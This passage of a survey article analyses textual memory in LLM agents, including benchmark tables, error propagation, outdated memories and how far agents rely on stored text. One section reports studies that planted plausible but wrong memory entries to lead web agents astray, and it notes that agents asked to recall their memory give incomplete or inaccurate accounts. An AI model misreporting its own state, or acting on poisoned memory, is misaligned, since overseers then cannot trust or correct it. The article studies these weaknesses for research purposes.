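| Memory | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen 2.5 72B |
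|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 35.0% | 41.3% |
| Scripts | 56.4% | 53.6% | 61.9% |
| Trajectories | 74.3% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| Both | 77.9% | 74.7% | 77.2% |

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, trajectories beat scripts on the test set with all three models, by 8 to 18 points. Between the development set and the test set, scores with scripts fell for every model, while scores with trajectories rose. These results are evidence against their conclusion that scripts generalise better to different tasks, while trajectories suit tasks similar to those already completed.

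Using both forms worked best, beating the better single form by 13 to 20 points on the development set but by only 3 to 8 on the test set. ALFWorld suits complete runs because its observations are short and Fang and colleagues stored correct reference solutions. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite on command-line tasks, where summaries beat records full of long explorations.

Results were less positive on the same study's travel-planning benchmark, TravelPlanner, which scores common sense separately from hard constraints, which are user requirements such as a budget. Hard-constraint scores fell for both GPT-4o and Claude, although Fang and colleagues write that every kind of memory improved scores on both benchmarks. GPT-4o's score fell from 12.9% without memory to 5.5% with scripts, 8.3% with trajectories and 9.8% with both. Claude's fell from 33.1% to about 30% with each kind. A plan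 for someone else's trip may show the agent how to plan but also lead it to neglect this user's budget.

*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of these forms on more varied tasks, with agents that learned from ten environments, including household simulations, online shopping and data analysis. LifeMem keeps complete runs and groups them by their underlying workflow, so a group can contain runs from different environments. A model then writes a general skill for each group. If a group becomes large and its runs too dissimilar, the system splits it.

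For a new task, LifeMem retrieves similar runs from the same environment and the skills of the groups those runs belong to. In the kettle example, it could show the agent an earlier refund from the same shop and a skill drawn from returns on several websites. The earlier refund gives the agent concrete actions that are valid on its current website, and the skill can include lessons from other websites.

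Qiu and colleagues compared this with Synapse and with two methods that extract general lessons or skills, ExpeL and AutoSkill. The scores below are averages over nine test sets with 1,230 tasks in total.

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 41.1% | 34.0% |
| Synapse | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| ExpeL | 41.9% | 43.9% | 43.3% |
| AutoSkill | 33.2% | 40.6% | 35.8% |
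| LifeMem | 44.1% | 48.0% | 46.5% |

LifeMem leads the next-best method by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but several of the test sets are small, so the standard error of such a difference is roughly two points. LifeMem and Synapse both show a much clearer advantage over having no memory. In the WebArena retest, however, Synapse's gains were tiny. One likely reason is that LifeMem's test had a large collection of training runs from the same environments, whereas the WebArena agents started with none.

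Web tasks were an exception that doesn't show in the overall averages. With DeepSeek, the agent scored 48.1% on the two web-browsing test sets when it had no memory and between 32.8% and 34.3% with each kind of memory, including LifeMem. With the other two models, AutoSkill did better on these tasks than LifeMem.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how later learning affected earlier tasks. They compared the agent's score on each environment right after learning it with its score after learning all of them. With GPT-4o mini, scores fell by an average of 7.0% for Synapse and rose by 5.7% for LifeMem. Similarity search may return less relevant examples as the store fills with runs from other kinds of work, and grouping the runs could help prevent this. The comparison didn't include Agent Workflow Memory, which already limits retrieval to one website.

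### Planner memory in the same test

*LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing all three forms. The study used a team for office work in which an orchestrator plans the task and assigns subtasks to agents for programs such as Word, Excel and email. The researchers collected 93 successful runs and gave them to the team in three forms. In the Synapse version, the orchestrator and the agents all received complete runs. In the workflow version, they all received routines that a model had extracted from groups of similar runs. In the LEGOMem version, the orchestrator received summaries of whole tasks, and each agent received the parts relevant to its own program.

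The table shows average success over three runs of 152 test tasks.

| Memory | GPT-4o for the whole team | GPT-4o orchestrator, GPT-4o mini agents | GPT-4o mini for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 35.3% | 24.8% |
| Synapse | 58.1% | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Workflows | 48.0% | 37.5% | 27.0% |
| LEGOMem | 58.4% | 48.0% | 38.2% |

With GPT-4o, LEGOMem beats Synapse by about half a task. Han and colleagues write that all versions of LEGOMem consistently beat the baselines, but two variants with more precise retrieval scored 57.1% and 55.3%, below Synapse. With GPT-4o mini, LEGOMem's lead grows to about nine tasks. Perhaps capable models can find what they need in a complete run, while weaker ones benefit from having it sorted for them.

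Workflows did worse than complete runs with all three teams, by 8 to 15 tasks. This may be because the orchestrator saw only a list of separate routines, while a complete run also showed how the subtasks fitted together. These workflows were adapted for teams, so the result is weak evidence about the original system.

Han and colleagues also varied which components received LEGOMem's entries. With GPT-4o, success was 53.3% when only the orchestrator had memory and 49.8% when only the agents did, compared with 58.4% when both had it. When the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, success was 35.3% both without memory and with memory given only to the agents. Retrieving separate entries for each subtask, as Agent S does, raised it to 40.4%.

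This seems to support giving planners a memory, but the orchestrator did more with its memory than Agent S's Manager does. The memory's entries included the agents' tool use, and the orchestrator consulted them every time it assigned a subtask. When the researchers restricted the memory to planning and replanning, success with GPT-4o fell from 58.4% to 53.5%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using past runs to guide the work as it progressed, and a narrative summary without actions might not have provided that guidance.

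The study did not include Agent S's own narrative and episodic memories, and the agents it tested called programs through code instead of clicking on a screen. None of the tests described here compares the original versions of all three designs in one agent.

### WebArena in 2026

Most of these comparisons used models that are now well behind the best. Steel.dev's leaderboard, last updated in May 2026, ranks agents on the original WebArena benchmark of Zhou and colleagues. The top entry is WebTactix, which runs on DeepSeek v3.2 and scores 74.3%, about four points below the human score in the original study. Agent Workflow Memory ranks 21st with its 35.5% from 2024.

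Newer results often come from *WebArena Verified*, a revision of WebArena whose developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the original. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.9% for its own largest model, 71.6% for both GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, and 71.3% for Claude Fable 5. *WebArena-Pro* leaves more room for improvement.

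NorthCUA's developers instead used written experience to produce training data. When their agents kept failing a hard task, a model turned what the agents had discovered into a written skill, and a separate agent tested it. The developers then gave the skill to an agent for a new attempt. If that agent succeeded, they could use its run as training data. Text can thus store experience temporarily before training adds it to a model's weights.

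Tasks that span several websites are still difficult. NorthCUA's largest model completed 583 of 764 tasks on single websites (76.3%) but only 17 of 48 across websites (35.4%). Memory could help most on these multi-site tasks, but WebArena has too few of them to measure its effect well. An agent with memory would have to complete nine or ten more of the 48 tasks than one without it for the difference to reach two standard errors, treating the two results as independent.

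## How errors in memory are carried forward

Suppose the home-goods shop's return form offers both refunds and exchanges, and the agent chooses "Exchange" for the customer who wanted a refund on the kettle. The shop confirms receipt of the request. A model judge sees a completed form and a confirmation page and approves the run, so the software stores it as a success. When another customer wants a refund for a lamp, the agent retrieves this run and copies the wrong choice. The judge will probably approve that too, and the memory will then contain two examples of the same mistake.

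This loop can occur in any agent that learns from its own attempts, including Agent Workflow Memory when it learns online. It did not occur with Synapse on Mind2Web because Synapse's memory there contained only human demonstrations.

### Copying past mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, use the term "experience-following" for the underlying tendency of an agent's output to resemble the output in a retrieved record when the new task closely resembles the recorded one. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of attack in network traffic. None of them operates a website, but all three use past inputs and outputs as examples, much as Synapse uses past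 runs.

Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so similar outputs don't prove that an agent is copying from memory. Two cars approaching the same kind of junction, for example, should take similar paths whether or not the agent has a memory. Changing the memory's contents is a better test. In one experiment, AgentDriver retrieved the same examples, but with its own stored predictions replaced by correct paths, and it did better from the start than with its ordinary memory. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that a model judge approved, the gap between ordinary and error-free memory grew over 2,000 tasks. This is good evidence that stored errors caused new ones.

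The researchers also compared four rules for adding to memory. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The strictest rule compared each attempt with the correct answer, as a stand-in for human review.

| What the agent added | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts approved by a model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
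| Attempts that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every attempt to memory hurt the first two agents and made no real difference to the third. Adding only the attempts the model approved helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver did worse with them than with its original 180 examples alone.

EHRAgent's "judge" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. About 1,780 of 2,392 attempts passed this check and were stored, but only about 750 attempts were correct, so more than 1,000 of the new records must have been wrong. Agent S relies on the same kind of signal, storing a subtask when a Worker reports DONE. The EHRAgent result suggests that such a filter is much better than none but can still leave most entries in memory wrong.

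Deleting records can also help. One policy removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved in recent tasks. This shrank the memory by 60–85% and lowered performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, so most of the records contributed little. Another policy removed records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. With the strict check, this policy raised EHRAgent's success from 38.9% to 42.7% and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. Nearly all the records it could delete had passed that check when they were added, so a correct attempt can still be a poor example. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records often resembled the new task but did not lead to a similar output, a problem they call misaligned experience replay.

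With the model judge, the same deletion policy lowered CIC-IoT Agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%, below the 60.3% it achieved without learning anything. An unreliable judge can therefore do harm both by letting bad records into memory and by later deleting good ones.

### Writing the same error again

Deleting a bad entry may not get rid of the error. Suppose a model reads the kettle run and writes the rule "To request a refund, choose Exchange." The agent follows this rule for several customers before a developer notices and deletes it. The runs in which the agent followed the rule are still in the memory, and a model that reads them to write new rules may well write the same one again.

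Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish these two mechanisms. In error propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty entry and uses it again. In error reproduction, a faulty entry shapes a run, and a model then writes the error into a new entry based on that run. For a single round of writing, they give a lower bound on the chance of storing a flawed rule:

$$\Pr(\text{flawed rule written and stored}) \geq q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

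Here $q$ is the chance that the model's source material includes a run made with a flawed rule in the prompt, $\alpha$ is the chance that the model then writes a flawed rule, and $\eta$ is the chance that the system stores it. The true probability can be higher because models also write flawed rules from unaffected runs. Deleting the original rule does not reduce $q$ while the old runs remain available. Checking new rules before storing them reduces $\eta$, and storing no rules makes it zero.

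Anti-Persistence, a proposed remedy, stores past runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it either shows the agent similar runs or has a model write guidance from them, and it discards the guidance after the task. The guidance can describe actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options based on what has worked on similar tasks.

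The researchers tested this with three open-weight models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents learned from 50 training tasks in each of ten rounds, and were then tested on separate tasks with their memories frozen. The table shows the final success rates, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the memory kept | Average success |
|---|---|
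| No memory | 40.6% |
| Past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Past runs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Agents with a memory nearly always did better than agents without one, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The title fits a narrower result, that adding stored rules to stored runs lowered success in seven of the nine combinations.

In a more direct test, the agent wrote guidance in the same way but either discarded or kept it. On ALFWorld, Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three models, succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 92.7% when it kept it. Discarding also helped the two models on WebShop, by 12.3 and 6.7 points respectively.

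These results are a good reason to be wary of stored rules, but they don't show that reproduction caused the harm. A stored rule was written for another task, so it may simply be less relevant than temporary guidance written for the current one. Ordinary propagation could also explain the difference.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked more directly at whether errors in memory reproduce. They flagged a rule if the success rate was at least five points lower when agents retrieved it. In most of the six settings, new rules were flagged more often if they came from runs guided by flagged rules. Errors could plausibly reproduce this way, but the evidence is still thin because agents may have retrieved the flagged rules mainly for harder tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

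The two mechanisms affect the three forms of memory to different degrees. Propagation is the main danger when memory stores whole runs, since the agent sees every action of the earlier attempt and may copy the wrong ones. Synapse writes no rules, but if the agent collects its own examples, a new run that copies an old mistake can still enter the store.

Workflows and the summaries in Agent S are at greater risk of reproducing errors, because a model keeps writing new entries from runs that earlier entries have influenced. For example, Agent Workflow Memory's zip-code routine copied its first steps from an older workflow, and would have copied any mistake in those steps too. Neither study tested these three systems for this, so this ranking is inferred from their designs.

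### How accurate does the judge need to be?

Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank tolerated a rather unreliable judge. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 72.7% of attempts correctly. The researchers also simulated judges with accuracies from 50% to 100% by randomly flipping some of the correct verdicts. Success was highest with perfect verdicts, but about the same for any accuracy between 70% and 90%.

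This seems to contradict the results for EHRAgent and AgentDriver, where stricter checks helped greatly. The explanation may be partly statistical. With 187 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an effect of a few points.

The judges also differed in accuracy. EHRAgent's finishing signal accepted so many wrong attempts that it can't have been right more than about 57% of the time, which is below the range where ReasoningBank's results were stable.

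A wrong verdict also does less damage in ReasoningBank. For the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, the verdict determined whether an attempt became an example to copy. ReasoningBank also learns from failures, so the verdict only determines what kind of lesson the model writes. If the judge approves the mistaken exchange, the model might still write sensible advice, such as "Look for a confirmation page before finishing", which leaves out most of the details that an agent could copy by mistake.

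ReasoningBank's prompt also gives the agent an explicit chance to ignore its memory. It describes the items as possibly helpful and requires the agent to discuss, at every step, whether to use each one. The agent sees items from only one past run, so it rarely has to deal with several bad entries at once.

The length of the task sequence probably matters as well. The gap between ordinary and error-free memory in AgentDriver widened over 2,000 tasks, and a sequence of 187 gives errors much less time to build up. The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas a real judge may approve every mistaken exchange for the same reason. The ReasoningBank result is reassuring about general advice used over a fairly short period, but it is little evidence about a judge that makes the same mistake for months, or about a memory of complete runs.

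A small experiment by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also suggests that the immediate harm from bad advice can be limited. They gave Qwen3-Coder-Next either correct or deliberately wrong rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. The agent succeeded on 23% of tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones, so correct rules added about five successes and wrong rules removed about one. However, the agent already failed most of these tasks without rules, so there were few successes that wrong rules could prevent.

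Better checking still seems worthwhile when it takes few resources. In another test, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before it entered the memory, and the success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%.

### Learning from failed runs

If the judge correctly identifies a failure, the system can discard the run or try to learn from it. Ouyang and colleagues compared these options on the shopping tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

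| Memory | Successful runs only | With failed runs | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% | +2 |
| Workflows | 44.4% | 42.2% | −4 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% | +6 |

All of these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense given what each system does with a failed run.

A failed run in Synapse's format looks just like a successful one. The mistaken exchange ends with a submitted form, and the record contains no sign that one choice was wrong. The rest of the run is still useful because it shows how to find the order and open the return form. This may be why failed runs did Synapse no obvious harm.

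Turning the run into a workflow could make the error worse. The induction prompt is designed to produce reusable routines, so the model might write one called "Request a refund" that includes choosing "Exchange". This routine would look like a recommended procedure but would no longer contain the customer's original request, which might have exposed the mistake.

ReasoningBank's separate prompt for failures could instead produce a lesson such as "Check that the selected option matches what the user asked for." Unlike a bare list of actions, advice can include what not to do. But complete failed runs can also help under the right conditions. For instance, Ferraz and colleagues' retrieval-trained model did much better on ALFWorld when given its own failed first attempts.

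A single label for a whole run also doesn't show whether the agent failed halfway through and recovered, or reached the right result by a wasteful route. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes strategy tips from clean successes, recovery tips from errors that the agent corrected, and optimization tips from inefficient successes.

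In one example, an agent tries to check out of an online shop without a payment method, gets an error, adds a payment method and tries again. The recovery tip records the error and the fix, with a warning against simply retrying. In another example, the agent empties a shopping cart by removing items one at a time, although a single command would do it. A judge would probably approve that run, and an ordinary memory of successful runs would preserve the slow method.

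To find the cause of a failure, a model works backwards through the agent's reasoning. An error at step 15 might come from an assumption made at step 3, so a lesson based only on the last few actions would miss the cause. The system also groups similar tips and merges duplicates. If two tips conflict, the one from a successful run takes priority. This rule limits the influence of failures, but it depends on the success labels being right. When no correct answer is available, the system infers the outcome from the agent's own reflections, which brings back the problem of weak judges.

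On AppWorld tasks that had not supplied any tips, a GPT-4.1 agent's success rate rose from 69.6% to 73.2% (117 to 123 of 168 tasks) when it was given the tips. A stricter score, which counts a scenario as complete only if the agent solves every variant of it (usually three), rose from 50.0% to 64.3% (28 to 36 of 56 scenarios). Six of the eight additional scenarios were among the hardest, where the agent went from completing 4 of 21 to 10 of 21. The tips may have made the agent more consistent, but these numbers are small.

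The results also depended on retrieval. With tips drawn from whole tasks and a limit of three matching tasks, the success rate was 66.7%, lower than without memory. On the easiest training tasks, the agent scored 100% without tips and 94.4% with them. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues did not test the three kinds of tip separately, so it is unclear how much the lessons from recoveries and inefficient runs contributed.

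### When the interface changes

A memory can also become wrong without any mistake by the agent or the judge. If the shop moves its return link to another menu, a run that was correct last month now leads to the wrong place.

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested this with real versions of GitLab, the software development platform used in WebArena. Agents built a memory on GitLab 15 and then used it, without updating it, for 180 tasks on GitLab 18. The paper compared them with agents that started with no memory on GitLab 18 and learned as they went.

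| Memory | Learned on GitLab 18 | Carried over from GitLab 15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% | −14.4 points |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% | −11.1 points |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% | +0.6 points |

The old memories often contained details, such as element identifiers, that no longer matched the page. This is to be expected with workflows, since some of those published in 2024 still included element numbers from the original run. ReasoningBank's drop is more surprising because its items are supposed to be general.

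The comparison probably overstates the damage from old memories. The agents with old memories could not learn from new experience on GitLab 18, while the others could, which may account for some of the difference. The test did not include an agent without memory on GitLab 18, so it doesn't show whether an outdated memory is worse than none.

SKILL.nb stores each step of a workflow as a written instruction, sometimes with code to carry it out. It checks whether the page is in the expected state before and after running the code. If a check fails, the agent falls back on the written instruction or a short statement of the step's purpose. The workflow can therefore remain usable even when a changed button breaks the code.

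Other systems separate details that change often from knowledge that lasts. *MobiAgent* (2025), a framework for phone agents, notes that stored click coordinates go out of date sooner than higher-level experience. Before repeating a click, it checks whether the same content is still at that position on the screen. *DeltaReplay* (2026) describes another system, MAGNET, that links the different appearances of a screen element to its function, so the agent can look for "the button that submits the form" even after its label has changed.

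A website can also interfere with a stored routine that is still correct. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested agents with learned skills on altered versions of three web systems while keeping the tasks the same. The alterations were changes to the site's layout or version, changes to the properties of page elements, and pop-up windows that blocked the agent's actions. All three made the agents less reliable, and the pop-ups had the largest effect. Updating the memory wouldn't solve the problem of pop-ups, because the routine is still correct and the agent only needs to close the window before continuing.

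An outdated procedure doesn't always cause an error. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a routine for buying the cheapest item in each of two categories, then added a discount that made a different pair cheaper. The model found the cheapest pair every time, with or without the routine. But the experiment consisted of only a handful of single runs, and the prompt listed every price and discount. On a real website, an agent that follows the old routine might never open the page that shows the discount.

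Some changes leave the pages looking the same, so comparing screens before a click would not catch them. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark, WK-Drift, reveals to the agent what has changed, which removes the hardest part of the problem. Its own benchmark, StaleWorld, makes such changes to the underlying database without notice and checks whether agents that reuse old knowledge then take wrong actions.

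Updating memory after a change can fix failures, but it can also introduce new errors. In a separate test by El Hattami and colleagues, when stored entries stopped working, Agent Workflow Memory recovered 58.0% of the failures through its normal updates and ReasoningBank recovered 63.0%. Their updates also caused new failures, with regression rates of 17.0% and 15.0% respectively. SKILL.nb, which tests a repair before accepting it, recovered 72.9% with a regression rate of 4.2%.

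## Whether readable memory explains what the agent does

Suppose a manager at the home-goods shop opens the agent's memory and finds the rule "To request a refund, choose Exchange." Changing "Exchange" to "Refund" takes a few seconds. Easy corrections like this are a large part of the appeal of readable memory. But the case for it rests on three premises:

1. People can read the stored text.
2. The agent acts on the content of that text.
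3. Reading the memory therefore lets people predict what the agent will do, and editing it lets them correct the agent.

A text file satisfies the first premise almost by definition, but the other two need evidence.

### Files that hardly anyone reads

People may not read an agent's memory even when they can. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. One opened the memory that OpenAI's Codex had built up and found more than a thousand lines, many about details of past executions. Eleven of the 12 rarely inspected individual entries, and ten typically checked the memory only after something had gone wrong.

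Large memories are also hard to audit. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* and other recent papers state that free text becomes redundant and inconsistent as it grows, and the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) states that memories that are not updated inevitably collect outdated or conflicting entries. Luo and colleagues point out that an outdated entry can still look relevant to the task, so it often causes failures without any obvious sign. If one entry recommends "Exchange" and another "Refund", the manager also has to know which one the agent will retrieve.

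Seven of the developers tried to check their agent's memory by asking the agent to repeat what it remembered. This is unreliable, and reading the memory file itself is safer. In *HEAMS*, a model judge checked whether agents reported every relevant entry without inventing any, and the agents' answers could be incomplete or inaccurate.

### Damaging the memory on purpose

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second premise by damaging raw experience (stored runs) and condensed experience (lessons drawn from runs).

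| Type of damage | Stored runs | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | delete the runs but keep the line that introduces them | delete the lessons but keep the line that introduces them |
| Shuffled | put the steps in random order | not tested |
| Corrupted | not tested | replace parts of the text with error markers |
| Irrelevant | substitute runs of unrelated tasks | substitute remarks on another subject |
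| Filler | not tested | substitute rows of symbols |

They also tried removing each part of the memory completely, including the line that introduces it.

The experiments covered four memory systems. ExpeL gives an agent general rules together with successful runs of similar tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet retrieves past answers and updates a list of useful strategies as the agent works. G-Memory shares runs and lessons among a team of agents. ReasoningBank provides only lessons. The 13 models ranged from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine benchmarks included exam questions, ALFWorld and WebArena.

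When agents had both runs and lessons, damaging the runs usually did much more harm than damaging the lessons. The table shows results for G-Memory with the largest Qwen3 model on ALFWorld's 134 household tasks.

| Memory | Task success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.4% | 105 |
| The team's own past runs emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Reference runs replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% | 64 |
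| Lessons replaced with rows of symbols | 77.6% | 104 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Its success rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps of the team's own past runs were shuffled, but damaging the lessons made little difference. Larger models completed more tasks but did not depend noticeably more on the lessons.

Question answering was an exception, because the runs often mattered little there too. On a set of 100 questions, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62 correctly with its memory intact and 63 to 65 with each kind of damage. The model could probably answer these questions from what it had learned in training.

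The most surprising result comes from ReasoningBank, which gives the agent lessons without stored runs. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena websites tested, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols had little effect and sometimes raised success slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contains. Alternatively, the agent might reason more carefully, even when the memory is nonsense, because ReasoningBank prompts it to discuss at every step whether its memory is useful.

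The test could also have missed a moderate effect. The four websites have between 106 and 187 tasks each, so the standard error of a success rate near 45% is roughly four or five points. ReasoningBank's advantage over no memory was 8.3 points with the same model in its developers' test. If half of that came from the content of the lessons, the loss on any one website could be hard to distinguish from random variation. But the same pattern appeared with three other models, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

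### Where the model's attention goes

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's output. For attention head $h$ in layer $l$, their score is:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{\top} \odot \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

The matrix $A_{h,l}$ contains attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when processing another. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly the model predicts the output, and its derivative measures how much the loss would change if those weights changed. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A token therefore scores highly if the model draws on it heavily and the output depends on that. Each part of the prompt receives the average of its scores, with an approximation that requires less computation for long prompts.

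On ALFWorld, the lessons scored low in every layer of Qwen3-32B. The stored runs had a moderate and steady influence, and the record of the current attempt dominated in the later layers. This fits the damage experiments, but the scores come from the prompt just before the agent's final action, so they wouldn't show whether a lesson about where to begin had shaped the first step. The score for the lessons' section also rose in the early layers when the section was empty, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model is using the content.

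### Lessons that mislead

Agents do sometimes act on lessons. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that agents completed without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types. The table gives the range across the four websites.

| Model | Distraction from the task | Reliance on wrong assumptions | Premature conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19–45% | 27–33% | 23–50% |
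| Qwen3-32B | 62–79% | 8–13% | 13–29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61–87% | 0–11% | 7–39% |

The agent with lessons relied on a wrong assumption when a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. It typed the search but didn't press enter, looked at the unrelated products already on the page, recalled a lesson about missing search results and reported that there were no such chargers. The agent without lessons pressed enter and found them. The agent with lessons also reached a premature conclusion when a user asked for the most recent order being processed. It reported the newest order even though it had noticed that this order was cancelled.

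The example of a lesson distracting the agent is less convincing. The user asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. One lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent gave the total from the list, which counted as a failure. Without lessons, the agent opened a cancelled order and reported $365.42, which counted as a success. But another example in the same paper dates that order to May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022, and the model judge seems to have been wrong to count the answer as a success.

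The three types also account for all the failures, so none is attributed to chance, even though agents often get different results when they repeat a task. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running an agent again without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had usually solved before. They then looked at tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory but failed with memory. A model judge compared the runs and decided whether the agent had failed because it followed something in its memory.

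| Memory | Failures examined | Agent followed a memory item | Item itself was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 101 | 49 | 31 |
| ReasoningBank | 78 | 37 | 15 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 68 | 32 | 2 |

The judge found no link to memory in about half of the failures with each system. The workflow results are especially useful because Zhao and colleagues didn't test workflows. Agents apparently follow them, and the problem is rarely an incorrect workflow. More often, the agent uses a workflow for an unsuitable task or carries it out badly. Checking only whether each workflow is correct would miss most of these problems. But these counts rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect the real cause of a failure.

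### Plausible mistakes

The corrupted lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were easy to recognise as damaged. In the example they print, error markers replace a few words of advice about searching, and the rest is legible. An agent could ignore the markers and follow the remaining advice, so its reaction is weak evidence of what it would do with a well-written lesson that is wrong, such as "choose Exchange".

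In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) wrote short instructions that named real buttons and links on a WebArena site but led to the wrong result. On 77 tasks, agents running on five models followed the wrong instruction at the first step in 63–72% of cases, according to a model judge. When Qwen3.5-27B followed it, its success rate was 23.5%, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without memory.

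They then built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks that each offer a tempting wrong path. The table shows how each kind of memory changed success, in percentage points, when the agent could see it at every step.

| Model | Success without memory | Helpful memory | Wrong memory | Memory for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
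| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

The content of the memories clearly mattered here, since helpful and wrong memories had the same format and similar lengths but opposite effects. The size of the effects is less informative because the 77 WebArena tasks were ones where memory had already changed the outcome for a Qwen model. Also, in one group of MemTrapBench tasks, the helpful memory supplied a value the agent needed and couldn't find on the page.

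Automatically generated memories had far less effect. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 684 WebArena tasks, success fell by 1.9 points with one Qwen model and rose by 1.7 with the other. This helps reconcile the results with those of Zhao and colleagues. Agents can depend heavily on a short text if it gives exact instructions for the current task, but lessons drawn from other tasks are often too vague or poorly matched to make much difference.

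Zhao and colleagues also mostly measured success rates, which can stay the same even when an agent changes its behaviour. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) studied context files, which are standing instructions that developers or models write for coding agents. Agents generally followed the instructions, ran more tests and explored more of the code, but their success rates didn't change significantly. We might have concluded from success rates alone that the agents ignored the files.

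### What this implies for the three forms

None of these experiments tested Synapse or Agent S, and Agent Workflow Memory appears only in the study by Lee and colleagues, so what follows is partly inference.

Synapse's memory consists of stored runs, the form agents depended on most, so reading a retrieved run should give a fairly good idea of what the agent will try. But dependence alone doesn't make behaviour predictable. Agents did much worse when given runs of irrelevant tasks, yet nobody could have predicted from those runs how each attempt would fail.

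Workflows lie between raw and condensed experience. They still list actions in order, so an agent can copy them much as it would copy a raw run. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that agents do follow them, but we don't know how an agent would react to a workflow with shuffled steps.

In Agent S, the episodic summaries probably influence the Workers more directly than the narrative summaries influence the Manager. Narrative memory is the closest of these forms to the lessons that agents often seemed to ignore, and Agent S merges it with web search results before the Manager plans. A developer can read the merged guideline and the plan to see whether the advice is still there, but may not be able to tell whether a particular idea came from memory or the web.

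Training may also make agents more dependent on memory. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the success rate of a model trained to keep notes during long tasks fell by 14.1 percentage points when the researchers erased its notes, and by 11.5 points when they substituted notes from another task. The model's own notes were about the task it was working on, and an agent needs such notes more than advice from past tasks.

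### Correcting the memory by hand

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators ensure people can easily inspect and edit an agent's memory, to support transparency, privacy and control. However, few experiments have measured whether editing the memory changes what the agent does.

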